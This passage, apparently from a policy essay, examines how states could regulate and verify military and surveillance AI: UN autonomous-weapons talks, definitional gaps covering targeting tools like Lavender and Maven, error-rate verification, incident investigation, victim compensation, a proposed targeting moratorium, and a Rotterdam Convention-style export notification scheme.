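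In November the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reports that they instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), says that states "should" test the weapons and take measures against bias in the data, but "must" have internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked in *Box IV* (2026) for the draft's testing and review measures to become legal obligations. The draft protects "the civilian population" without mentioning nationality.

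A later draft, from July 2026, went further and, according to the ICRC, required weapons to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. Some of that draft may not have survived, since Austria complained, in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

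One provision that had already been dropped would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wants it restored because other targets can stop being military. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A naval building that becomes a school poses the same danger.

The largest gap is in the definition. The agreed elements cover systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Lavender and Maven recommended targets that people then approved, so an ordinary reading covers neither. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, points out that the definition may still be very broad. It covers any "combination" of weapons and components that can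 act alone, so software in a network could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because its output might feed one. If Sari is right, the rules could cover Maven when it is connected to an autonomous drone, but would not when it is used to advise a pilot.

The United States and China have discussed human involvement between themselves. After their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even a written agreement would not limit errors, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has taken part in the decision.

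### Which promises could outsiders check?

A rule of equal treatment would be easy to write. It would bar agencies from using a lower threshold, less testing or less human review for foreigners than for citizens. Where one system scans both groups, as Mobile Fortify does, an inspector could check compliance by reading the software's settings and the agents' instructions. But the rule would also need a fixed minimum standard. Sloane objects that Margalit and Walzer's principle of equal treatment would let North Korea, which would readily endanger its own civilians, endanger other countries' civilians just as much. Without a minimum standard, an AI rule would have the same flaw, because China, for example, could comply by treating foreigners as badly as its police platform treats Uyghurs.

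Targeting needs a fixed limit in any case, since there are usually no citizens to compare with. To be 95% confident that a system meets a limit of fewer than 1% wrong flags, an examiner has to verify about 300 flags and find no mistakes. For a limit of 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. A border agency could do this with fingerprints and court records. An army could not easily establish whether 300 men in Gaza were fighters, but it could test whether its software marks known schools and clinics as military sites.

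Border agencies and police can realistically publish error rates, as London's police have shown. The main risk is that agencies choose flattering definitions, such as counting anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct result, so an agreement would have to define what counts as an error and the total that errors are divided by. Armies need more secrecy, but they could safely publish how many reports of civilian deaths they received and in how many cases an investigator interviewed a witness. Groups such as Airwars could then compare the number of reports with their own records.

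It is easier to verify that a state investigates incidents than that its AI is accurate, because people near a strike know that it happened and can see whether a report appears. However, the Geneva draft's duty to investigate is weak, because the investigation is internal and covers only incidents that may have broken the law of war. An honest mistake may break no law, so the duty could miss the cases that reveal unreliable software. Civil aviation offers a better model. Under the rules of the Chicago Convention, states investigate accidents to prevent future ones rather than to assign blame, and a country whose citizens died may appoint an expert to follow the investigation. A state at war would be very unlikely to admit an enemy's expert, but it might accept one from a neutral country.

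Requiring states to compensate foreign victims would change their incentives most directly. In the two-state example, a state would no longer gain from using its loose system if it had to pay the other state's victims more than 7 for the harm, or about half the full amount. This would be true even if the victims' state could not retaliate. Outsiders could easily check whether the state was paying, since people who received nothing would complain. Human Rights Watch wants accessible ways for victims of military AI to obtain a remedy. A powerful state would be hard to persuade, because it would see itself as giving up a gain and getting nothing in return.

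Stronger partners can bargain for reciprocal safeguards. Irion wants the EU to insist that the United States protect Europeans' data as it protects Americans' data. The EU has something to offer in return because American companies depend on data from Europe, but Somalia has no such leverage. A network of such bargains would protect foreigners with influential governments and leave out those who most need protection. Irion also proposes binding multilateral rules on AI surveillance, with a national security exception limited to genuine defence. These would be more useful than separate bargains, if states would sign them.

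Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, until states can guarantee reliability and meaningful human control. This would avoid arguments about acceptable error rates, but it would be the hardest proposal to verify. The damage from a strike looks the same whether software or an analyst chose the target, and an army could say that AI had only informed a human decision. Investigators might learn how targets were chosen from leaked documents or former officers, as they did with Lavender, but often only after many people had died. A moratorium should still allow software that removes targets from a list, such as a program that detects playgrounds.

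### A precedent from hazardous chemicals

States have already agreed on rules for exporting products that a government considers too dangerous for its own people. Under the Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004, a country that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home must notify the importing country before the first export. For chemicals on the convention's list, each country decides whether to allow imports, and exporting countries must make their companies comply. A country that refuses a listed chemical must refuse it from every source and stop making it for domestic use, so it can't use safety as a pretext to protect its own industry.

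A similar agreement on AI could require a government to notify a buyer's government when it has banned a system at home, or restricted it because of poor test results. That would be useful for face recognition, crime prediction and border screening. The EU AI Act bans some systems within the Union but does not itself stop European companies from selling them elsewhere. Notification would also require states to reveal differences between their domestic and foreign standards that outsiders would otherwise struggle to find.

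The convention's record is mixed. It does not ban exports, and a factory in England kept exporting the weedkiller paraquat long after the EU, which then included Britain, banned its use in 2007. Adding a chemical to the list normally requires consensus, and a few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, since 2006. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. An AI version would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can inspect a drum of pesticide but not a model that a foreign police force uses over the internet.

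Consent also comes from the importing government rather than from the people the product may harm. A government that wants software to monitor a minority may accept it even if it wrongly flags many people. Notification also does not protect people whom a foreign army targets with its own system, because their government imports nothing and has no chance to refuse.
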